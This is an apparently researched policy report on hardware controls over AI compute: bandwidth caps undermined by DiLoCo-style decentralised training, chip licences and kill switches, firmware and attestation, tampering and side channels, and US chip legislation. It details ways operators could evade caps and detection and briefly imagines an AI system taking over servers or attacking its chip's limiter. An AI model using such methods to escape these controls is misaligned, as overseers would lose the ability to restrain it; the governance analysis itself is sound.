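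In basic DiLoCo, all this data still crosses the links at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. It also lets pods keep training while a fragment is in transit.

Both versions still require the pods to keep pace with each other, but Decoupled DiLoCo does not. A central program combines the fragments as soon as enough pods have reported, and a pod that falls behind catches up later. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when they all trained as one group and 86% when they were split into 16 independent groups. An authority could therefore no longer hold up the whole run by slowing a few pods, which it could do with ordinary synchronised training.

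Compression reduces the traffic further. SparseLoCo, a related method, sends only the largest changes, rounds them to fewer bits, and saves what it left out for later exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how its developers used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with participants who did not have to trust each other. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picked the largest changes in each block. Recording a change's position within its block takes 12 bits, compared with up to 37 for a position anywhere in the model.

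Other methods remove the central server. In *SPICE* (2026), copies of the model exchange data directly with a changing set of neighbours. *SPICE* matched the quality of another such method with an eighth of the traffic, in tests on models of up to 551 million parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also drops the requirement that all copies match exactly after an exchange, which makes training less vulnerable to failed connections. An authority could not stop such a run by finding and blocking a central server.

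It is less certain how rarely pods can exchange data without harming the model. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, another team found slightly worse results with 125 steps and worse still with 500. The compression method CocktailSGD shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the results, but that was for fine-tuning an existing model. Covenant-72B shows that infrequent, compressed exchanges can work for a model as large as the one in the example, but not that both figures hold at that size.

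If they did, the example would change a great deal. The table shows the average communication time per step for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Link speed per pod | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 5.6 s | 0.01 s | 0.0001 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 37 min | 4.5 s | 0.04 s |
| 100 Mb/s | 6.2 h | 45 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 Mb/s | 26 days | 75 min | 45 s |

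Suppose the arithmetic for each step takes six seconds and the pods can communicate while they calculate. With compression and an exchange every 500 steps, a 100 Mb/s link would cause no delay. At 1 Mb/s, the example run would take about 7.5 times as long as on fast links. The developer could avoid this delay by exchanging data about every 3,700 steps, if the model still trained well enough with such infrequent exchanges.

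A slowdown of 7.5 times is still a serious obstacle, but it is far less than 100 times. A country with enough chips might accept it, especially if its rivals faced the same limit. Scher and Thiergart anticipated methods of this kind when they chose their cap, but they assumed an exchange every 100 steps and a model almost six times as large. Larger models have more gradients to send, so the same cap restricts them more. The cap also restricts mixture-of-experts models more, relative to the arithmetic they need. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its pods would exchange changes to 18 times as many weights as each token uses.

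### Tighter caps, smaller pods and longer delays

An authority could respond by lowering the cap, but to slow the example run 100 times, it would have to allow only 75 Kb/s per pod. At 17 bits per token, that is about 4,400 tokens a second, roughly half of what Scher and Thiergart expect a pod to generate when serving the 405B model and about a ninth of what it can process as input. Operators could compress the text, and Scher and Thiergart think tokens could shrink to less than one bit each. But the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for serving has narrowed. For the 405B model, exchanging data every 500 steps and compressing it 117-fold would reduce the gap from a factor of 1.5 million to about 26. Scher and Thiergart think new methods are unlikely to close it completely.

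Smaller pods slow training further only if the bandwidth cap shrinks with them. A pod of 16 chips has to send the same 280 GB as a pod of 128, so the exchange takes equally long if each pod has a 1 Mb/s link. But 16 chips serve only about an eighth as many users, so an eighth of the bandwidth should be enough. With 125 Kb/s per pod and the same total number of chips, the example run would be about 60 times slower instead of 7.5 times. Serving users would also become somewhat less efficient, because large models run better on larger pods.

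Very small pods also hinder training more than serving, because training needs more memory. Ordinary training keeps the weights, their gradients and several running averages in memory, which typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 1.1 TB, which would fill eight H200s. Serving the model in 16-bit form takes 140 GB plus room for the KV caches, which fits on two. A pod of four H200s could therefore serve the model but not train it in the usual way. The developer could move some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory or store it in fewer bits, so the small pod would make training harder but not impossible. Smaller models would not have this problem.

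Dividing the same chips into more pods means combining more copies of the model, which can lower its quality. In SPICE's tests on a model with 551 million parameters, the prediction error with SparseLoCo rose from 2.71 to 2.78 as the number of copies grew. SPICE's method lost less quality than the other decentralised methods tested, so developers may be able to limit this loss.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to some connections, in case a developer avoids the limited links by sending data through the servers' CPUs. The delay would be effective against training that splits each matrix across chips. A model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer would need 320 exchanges for each training step, so a delay of 10 milliseconds per exchange would add 3.2 seconds to each step. But the same delay would have no noticeable effect on pods that exchange data once every 500 steps, or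 about every 50 minutes. Delay and bandwidth limits therefore restrict different training methods, and only a low bandwidth cap would slow DiLoCo much.

O'Gara and colleagues expect improvements in decentralised training to weaken limits on links more than they weaken chip licensing or location checks, which do not depend on how chips communicate. They also note that developers already want to train across several sites for commercial reasons. Research that weakens these limits will therefore continue whether or not anyone tries to evade a treaty.

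### Reinforcement learning

The example assumes that pods have to combine gradients. Much of the work in *reinforcement learning*, which developers use to train reasoning models, doesn't require this. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, which the cap deliberately allows. Scher and Thiergart recognised in 2024 that their limit might do little if generating training data came to make up most of the cost of training.

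Suppose nine-tenths of the computation goes into writing attempts. A developer with ten pods could use nine to write them and one to update the weights, so no gradients would have to leave the training pod. If each of the nine wrote 8,000 tokens a second, the training pod would receive attempts at 1.2 Mb/s, and light compression would bring that under the cap.

The other nine pods still need the updated weights, and the cap slows their delivery. Sending 140 GB to a pod takes 13 days at 1 Mb/s. In the meantime the pod would keep writing attempts with an old version of the model, and those attempts are usually less useful for improving the new one. But the full-speed window in Scher and Thiergart's design would let the developer send new weights every 48 hours, even if the window allowed only incoming data. The developer could also train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the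 model unchanged. If the added weights were a thousandth of the model's size, they would take up 140 MB and reach a pod in 19 minutes.

A cap on links would therefore slow reinforcement learning much less than ordinary training, and a developer who updated only a small set of weights might hardly be slowed at all. To restrict this kind of training, an authority would also have to control which weights enter a pod. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that could help by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. A device at the edge of a data centre would miss weights that moved between pods inside it, so each pod would need its own, and operators would have to account for every update they loaded, however small.

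## Who may order a limit, and how the chip checks the order

To use any of the limits described so far, somebody has to detect work that calls for a limit, authorise the limit, and then get the chip to apply it. Each step can fail even if the others work. For example, a chip may check orders perfectly and still slow down harmless research because the people who sent the order misjudged what the chip was running.

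### One order, from suspicion to slowdown

Suppose a regulator has allowed a data centre to run finished models but not to train new ones. Power and network records suggest that several thousand of its chips are training a large model. The operator can't explain the records, so the regulator decides to slow the chips to a quarter of their normal speed.

The regulator writes the order and adds a *digital signature*, which its software calculates from the exact wording of the order and a secret number called the *private key*. Every chip contains a matching *public key* and uses it to check that the signature fits the wording. Nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature. If the operator changed "a quarter" to "all", the signature would no longer fit and the chip would reject the order.

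A signature doesn't show that an order is recent. The operator could save an old order that allowed full speed and send it to the chip again. To prevent this, the chip generates a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the regulator. The regulator signs the order and the nonce together, and the chip accepts only an order that contains its latest nonce. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes 128-bit nonces. Even after a million chips had each used 3.65 million of them, the chance that a new nonce matched an old one would be about one in 10²⁶.

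The circuit Forzani designed checks an order in about a microsecond, and the chip then passes the new setting to its limiter. Nearly all the delay between a suspicion and a slowdown therefore comes from people investigating and deciding.

But the operator could disconnect the chip so that the order never arrives. Petrie points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, shielded from radio and not connected to the internet. Many designs therefore work like a *dead man's switch*, in which the chip runs at full speed only while it has recent permission. In the example, the regulator would stop issuing full-speed licences and offer quarter-speed ones instead. An operator who cut the connection would receive neither.

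However, a network failure would also stop harmless work. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so the operator has time to restore the connection or fetch a new licence by satellite or on a storage device.

### How well can anyone detect training?

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods already exist as working systems. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods have no clear path to being built.

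Methods for detecting AI training can be deployed now when the operator cooperates, as in the tests where a classifier reached 95% accuracy. Cloud companies already collect, for billing and fraud detection, much of the information such a classifier uses, but each has records only of its own customers, and nobody collects such records for private data centres.

Power alone is a much weaker signal. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, which any electricity meter at the site would pick up. But a climate simulation or financial model can draw the same steady power. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

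The H100 already has counters that record its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses and the data it sends over its links. A regulator could use these counts to estimate how much training a chip has done. But NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging programs, and they are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an operator who wants to cheat.

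A developer can disguise training in at least two obvious ways. One is to exchange data rarely. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, a model built by volunteers and companies in different places, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so their network traffic did not look like that of an ordinary training run. The other is to split the work. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory divide into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each and spread over several cloud companies. None of the companies would notice a large run unless they shared their records.

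Ansari rates detection that can withstand such tricks as near-term, which seems optimistic when nobody has tested it systematically.

A dead man's switch makes detection less important, because the regulator can refuse a licence until the operator shows what the chips are for. For example, inspectors could visit before each renewal. Inspections could be used today, but they take a lot of labour and can't cover the time between visits.

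### Three places to check a licence

The simplest place to check the order is the firmware that already controls the chip's clock. O'Gara and colleagues call this *offline licensing*, because the chip stores its licence and doesn't need a permanent connection. The H100 has most of the necessary parts. NVIDIA builds secret keys into each chip at the factory. At startup, the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature, and it can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. Intel has sold something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor after the customer pays for them.

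A firmware licence could impose a partial slowdown as easily as a stop. The RAND scheme, for example, falls back to 1% of performance, and firmware could set any other speed in the clock's range. The licence would take up almost no extra chip area. But one routine enforces it for the whole chip, so a single flaw could let users bypass it on every chip with the same firmware. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, and developed the newer design because physical attacks could target such single points of failure.

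*FlexHEG*, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", puts the check in a separate *guarantee processor*. This processor sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor could enforce more complicated rules than a simple licence. It could count the operations in a training run across many chips without counting any twice, or record which data the run used. In principle, it could also slow a chip by letting data through at a lower rate. The processor takes up no space on the AI chip, but nobody has published how much it would slow normal work. On an H200, it would have to handle up to 900 GB a second from NVLink alone. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but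 they expect strong physical protection to take several years.

Petrie's embedded off-switches spread the check across the chip in thousands of small *security blocks*. Each block performs a minor but essential job, such as sending data left or right according to its address, and keeps a count called the *usage allowance*:

- The allowance is zero when the chip starts.
- A valid licence adds a fixed amount.
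- Each operation the block performs subtracts one.
- At zero, the block stops doing its job.

If even a few blocks stop, the chip's results become useless. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors, to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the block's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if that protection tripled the size of each block, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip, so area is unlikely to determine whether manufacturers adopt the design.

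The blocks can only stop the chip, but an authority could use them to limit its average speed. If each day's licence covered six hours of full-speed work, a training run would take four times as long. The operator would still choose when to use those hours, and the chip would run at full speed during them. That may be acceptable for training, but it would be a poor restraint on a running model that could do serious harm within those six hours.

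| Design | Slowdown or stop | Area on the AI chip | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | either | almost none | near-term; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
| FlexHEG | either, in principle | none, but needs a second processor and an enclosure | requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | stop, or a lower average through rationing | about 0.5% | requires R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work started at the end of 2026, the hardware would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, an authority would have to rely on firmware or on operators to comply. The rule might also become unenforceable during the wait, because enforcement depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

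### Who should hold the private key?

**The owner.** A data centre could lock its own chips so that they would be worthless to a thief. If it kept the key that unlocks them offline, it could also restrain an AI system that had taken over its servers. This arrangement is the least controversial because it would give outsiders no power over the chips, but it can't restrain the owner.

The **manufacturer** could order the limits. NVIDIA already signs its chips' firmware, so it would need little new organisation to issue licences. It might want to, since O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have broken its terms of service by connecting gaming cards to train AI. But the company would be enforcing limits on its best customers, and the government with authority over it could order it to use its signing key.

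**One government** could hold the key for ordering limits. It could investigate, punish and hold hearings, which a manufacturer can't. If chips reached a banned country, it could stop renewing their licences. But other countries' data centres would depend on its goodwill. Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable and considers remote disabling speculative for political reasons, although the technical side only requires R&D. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and has no switch to turn them off. A government could also abuse the key at home, for example against critics or to help large AI companies keep out competitors.

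**Several governments.** Each government could hold its own key, and a licence would need signatures from all of them or from a majority. The number required decides who has power over whom. With five governments and a dead man's switch, it works out like this:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| one | five | one |
| three | three | three |
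| five | one | five |

If one signature is enough, any country can license its own chips and ignore the others, but if all five must sign, any country can shut down the chips of the other four. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, but a country that expects to be outvoted has little reason to join. Ansari rates joint control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one government doesn't answer.

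Whoever holds the keys must also avoid losing them. If every copy of a key were lost, the chips that depend on it could never get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all.

### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress for tracking chips and American experts who had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technology. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such feature.

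A few days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that NVIDIA's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would find and use them. He compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to give the government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Reber accepted features like remotely locking a lost phone, because the owner chooses to turn them on.

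Supporters of chip licensing have partial answers. Petrie's blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who takes one apart finds no secret. There is also no "off" command to send, though a hacker could still stop the chips by blocking their licences. Long-lasting licences would give the owner time to respond. Requiring several signatures would make it harder for one government or thief to misuse the system.

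Another reply is that such controls could lead to freer trade. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might restrict fewer countries if they could check where chips are and what the chips are doing, but that a government would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing restrictions. The rules would also affect few devices, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

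These replies address hacking better than ownership. Reber's phone comparison depends on the owner being able to refuse a limit, and a limit the owner can refuse does not restrain the owner. A buyer in China would have to trust whoever held the keys, however well the circuits worked. An openly documented design with joint control might reduce that distrust, but the reaction to the H20, which NVIDIA says has no such switch, suggests that some would remain.

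### What US law would require

The main US proposal on security features for exported chips, the Senate's *Chip Security Act*, deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place usually sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

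The original bill could also have led to throttling. It required the Commerce Department to study ways of verifying workloads and of changing how illegally acquired chips function. If the department found any of these methods appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as covering both reduced performance and a kill switch.

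Lawmakers then moved away from that idea. According to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved its version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, said it prohibits the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function.

The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as a change to the annual defence bill, is more explicit. It states that none of its provisions direct the Commerce Department to require features that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. The amendment doesn't require hardware changes for location checks, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. Its list no longer includes the two studies that might have led to throttling.

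The amendment would give the department a year to issue final rules and let it accept audits or signed declarations instead of location pings. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post about the similar text from March, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrived.

The wording limits what the new law would direct the department to do, but it does not forbid kill switches, and it preserves the department's other powers under export law. The courts would have to decide whether those powers cover a remote limit.

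Congress had not finished with the bill by 9 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three chip measures in the House's final version:

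| Measure | Aim | Limit on a running chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | detect smuggled chips | no, if the text keeps the June wording |
| AI Overwatch Act | block sales of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and some other countries for at least 18 months | no |
| Match Act | restrict sales of chipmaking equipment | no |

The measures gained support after senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China. A year earlier, NVIDIA had led a successful effort to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The company's position on tracking is less clear than its position on kill switches. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an account by Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that NVIDIA's representatives had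 told him "yeah, of course we can do this", while NVIDIA's industry association was calling the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". NVIDIA did not comment.

China objects to the measures even when they don't include a kill switch. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest in July.

None of this would let a US authority slow AI companies at home, where the June text doesn't apply. If Congress wanted that power, the quickest way would be to order the companies to set clock or power limits with the tools they already have, and to send inspectors to check. That would depend on the companies' honesty between inspections, but it would need no new chips.

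### The calls to pace AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A throttle that several governments controlled together could be one such tool.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the largest AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government could enforce these rules on companies through inspectors and courts, without a limiter in the chips. A limiter would matter more if a company disobeyed, or if a treaty applied the same waiting period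 to data centres abroad.

### False alarms and appeals

Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms if forbidden work were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large jobs are forbidden, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the forbidden jobs but also flag 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The published accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between forbidden and permitted jobs, so the real share of false alarms could be higher or lower.

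An authority that acted automatically on every alarm would therefore mostly punish innocent operators. It could instead use the detector to decide whom to question, and order a limit only after a person had reviewed the case. However, a dangerous job would continue at full speed in the meantime.

A partial slowdown makes this choice easier because it wastes less computing time if it turns out to be a mistake. Halving the speed of 10,000 chips for two days wastes 240,000 chip-hours, while stopping them wastes 480,000. An authority could slow the chips as soon as an alarm looked serious, and stop them only if the operator failed to explain the work. A firmware limit suits this approach better than Petrie's blocks, which can't hold a chip at a lower speed.

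The length of a licence also affects appeals. If licences last a week, an operator who is refused a new one has up to a week to appeal before the chips stop, but the authority may have to wait just as long to stop a dangerous job. Hour-long licences let the authority act much faster but leave the operator almost no time to appeal. To address both problems, the authority could issue short licences and renew them automatically during an appeal, with the chips running at reduced speed until an independent body had heard the case.

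Petrie leaves open how the authority should make its decisions. The June amendment comes closest to setting a procedure. It would require the department's rules to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone had to report that a chip had failed its location check. That would protect an owner whose equipment had broken down, but not one whose permitted work looked like forbidden training.

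## Tampering, information leaks and faults

An operator who wants to restore a chip's full speed can attack the limiter instead of appealing the limit. Chip security normally protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the user may be the attacker, with a strong economic or military motive. Whether the limit holds depends on how much of the machine the attacker can access.

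### Four levels of attacker

The weakest attacker is a program without administrator rights, and an AI model running on the chip starts at this level. An administrator controls the driver and the server's management controller. Someone with physical access can open the server, measure the chip's power use and disturb its voltage. A state with a chip laboratory can also alter individual circuits, and might tamper with the design or the factory. These are the results one would expect:

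| Attacker | Software setting | Limit in signed firmware | Limit in fuses or circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without administrator rights | should hold | should hold | should hold |
| Administrator | fails | should hold unless the firmware has a flaw | should hold |
| Group with physical access and equipment | fails | may fail | may fail on some chips |
| State with a chip laboratory | fails | probably fails | fails on single chips, but should hold across thousands unless the state altered the design |

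The lower rows largely follow Ansari, who expects companies to look for flaws in software and firmware rather than attack the chip physically. Signed firmware can stop most of that in principle. Well-funded criminal groups can buy the equipment for some physical attacks. NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for clouds that many customers share, not to withstand those attacks.

A state could defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much. Ansari considers a back door added in the design or at the factory more serious, because every chip in the production run would have it. Petrie's off-switches are meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so they could still succeed if a few chips were unlocked.

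### Secure boot and old firmware

A firmware limit is useless if the owner can install different firmware. *Secure boot* prevents this by checking each piece of firmware before it runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
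2. The driver tells this processor where to find the next piece of firmware, and supplies a signature and a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the firmware's contents.
3. The security processor checks both and starts the firmware only if they match.
4. That firmware checks and starts the main management firmware.

Secure boot shows who made the firmware, but not whether it works as intended. NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed because a genuine NVIDIA driver lifted it.

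An owner could get around a limit by reinstalling genuine but outdated firmware. For example, if version 5 has a flaw that lets users remove the limit and version 6 fixes it, the owner could go back to version 5, which still has a valid signature. *Rollback protection* prevents this by having the chip record the lowest version it will accept and never lower that number. Scher and Thiergart consider this critical for any firmware rule that has to change over time. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives a real example. For operators who use the security features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper server boards, NVIDIA does not support returning to 1.7.1 or earlier. Such restrictions may leave an operator stuck with an update that causes problems.

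Rollback protection does not make anyone install a firmware update. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington research centre CNAS, proposes a security module that would stop the chip from working until its firmware was up to date. This would fix known vulnerabilities quickly, but a faulty update could disrupt every chip at once.

### Attestation

An authority also needs to know which firmware a remote chip is running. *Attestation* lets the chip prove this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100. During startup, the chip combines its built-in secret key with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

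The person checking the report first confirms that the keys trace back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. They then compare the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also shows whether secure boot is on and includes a nonce, which prevents an operator from passing off an old report as new.

A valid attestation report shows that the firmware is genuine, but not how fast the chip is running. An operator could run approved firmware and still remove an ordinary clock lock. Attestation would cover a limit only if the limit were part of the firmware or of the configuration that the chip measures.

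Gu and colleagues also found gaps in how the H100 protects its communication with the server, which they reported to NVIDIA. The chip encrypts the contents of commands but leaves some of the surrounding data readable and changeable, so an attacker who controls the server might repeat, reorder or drop commands. If an authority sent its orders this way, an attacker might be able to drop an order for the chip to slow down. A dead man's switch would avoid this problem.

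Until recently, this protection covered only one GPU at a time, which Ansari saw as its main limitation for large training runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs and includes them in the attestation.

### When the signatures themselves are weak

Secure boot, attestation and licences depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect chip firmware. NVIDIA's boot process uses RSA signatures and Petrie's design uses elliptic curves. Neither is among the newer *post-quantum* standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

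Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to the new standards faster. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), a post for the security company wolfSSL, lists firmware signing and the hardware that checks it among the agency's top priorities. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

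A limiter could easily become such equipment, because fixing the public key and the checking method in the circuit prevents the manufacturer from repairing them as well as preventing an owner from replacing them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. To address this, Petrie proposes building several kinds of security block into each chip, some with post-quantum signatures and some with no cryptography.

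A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. An attacker who had recorded all 100 licences after 100 months would know at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year.

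### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

*Tamper resistance* makes a physical attack difficult, for example with a sealed enclosure or with security circuits so close to essential ones that an attacker would probably damage both. *Tamper evidence* only ensures that an attack leaves a mark. Ansari argues that evidence, backed by inspections, is the more realistic standard. Cheating only has to cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, while cheating by states has to leave traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear plants follow the same principle.

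Random inspection works because a large training run needs many chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the operator has altered 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they always recognise an altered chip. If the operator has altered only ten, the chance is about 26%, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model.

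CNAS similarly considers tamper-evident chips a promising and fairly feasible next step, and sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. Chips that resist tampering without inspections would come later.

Tamper evidence has three weaknesses. First, an attack on the firmware leaves no physical mark. Second, a back door added at the factory leaves none either, because the chip has looked the same since it was made. Petrie suggests looking for such back doors by taking apart a sample of chips and comparing images of their circuits with the approved design, but this destroys the sample. Third, tamper evidence deters only those who fear being caught. A government that openly left a treaty could turn inspectors away and take as long as it needed to remove the limits, so only tamper resistance would help against it.

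A chip can be designed to disable itself when someone breaks its seal, as in the FlexHEG design. An attacker then loses the use of the chip immediately, without an inspection, but a false alarm during a repair could ruin an expensive chip.

### Clock changes that reveal data

Power management can also leak information. Because a chip's power use depends on the data it processes, a chip at its power limit runs the same program more slowly on some data than on other data. Someone who can time the program may learn something about the data without reading it. Engineers call this a *side channel*.

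*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes a well-known example, Hertzbleed. On Intel and AMD processors, it let attackers infer information about secret keys from the response times of cryptographic software, even over a network. Programmers usually prevent timing attacks by making the software take the same number of clock cycles regardless of the key, but that doesn't help when the length of a cycle depends on the data.

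*Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect on GPUs. AMD's RX 6600, a gaming card with a 100 W power limit, ran at about 2.5 GHz when adding whole numbers and 2.16 GHz when dividing them. Its clock speed also fell steadily as more bits changed between one step and the next. NVIDIA's RTX 3060 stayed at about 1.9 GHz throughout, but its power and temperature varied with the data.

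The researchers used this to make a web page reconstruct a picture from another website, which the browser should have kept private. The chip ran slightly slower on white pixels than on black ones. The pictures were recognisable when 70 to 90% of the pixels were right. The RX 6600 needed about eight seconds for each pixel, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take about 22 hours.

In another test, the researchers recorded the clock speed and power draw of the GPU in an Apple M1 chip while the computer loaded one of 100 websites. A classifier identified the correct site 51% of the time on the computer it was trained on and 27% of the time on a different computer model, compared with 1% for random guessing.

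When Taneja and colleagues fixed the clock, the difference in timing disappeared. A tight power cap can therefore create this leak, while a clock lock set low enough to keep the chip below its power limit can close it. The lock slows lighter work, because the chip can no longer use its spare power to run faster. It also doesn't stop programs from reading the power and temperature sensors. In *Energon* (2025), a program with ordinary user rights used GPU power and heat readings to identify the family of a language or vision model with over 89% accuracy, and details of its structure with 100% accuracy. Restricting access to the sensors would prevent this, but would make it harder for customers to monitor their own work.

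Inspectors can use the same kind of leak to find hidden training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that an operator could fake the chip's own readings or replay old ones from permitted work. It proposes an inspector-owned current sensor on the GPU's power supply.

### GateBleed

Chips also save power by switching off idle units, which is called *power gating*. A unit takes time to wake up, so a slow start shows that nobody has used it recently. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) studied this in AMX, a matrix unit in Intel's server processors that does a similar job to a GPU's tensor cores. AMX has five power levels. An instruction takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully awake and up to 20,000 if it has been idle for a long time.

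In their attack, a program without special rights shares a processor core with an AI model. It times its own AMX instructions to find out whether the model has just used the unit. The researchers tested this on models that do different amounts of work for different inputs:

| What the attacker learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which of two experts a language model used | 100% |
| Whether an image classifier stopped early | 99.72% |
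| Whether a sentence was in a language model's training data | 81% |

The last result could matter in court, for example if a company had trained a model on private medical records. But the researchers built their language model with one large and one small expert, and the training sentences tended to go to the small one. A later article on the same attack, *GATEBLEED* by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, calls the results upper limits. When the two experts differed by only two layers, accuracy at telling them apart fell to 46%, no better than guessing. Many commercial models use experts of equal size, which should be harder to tell apart.

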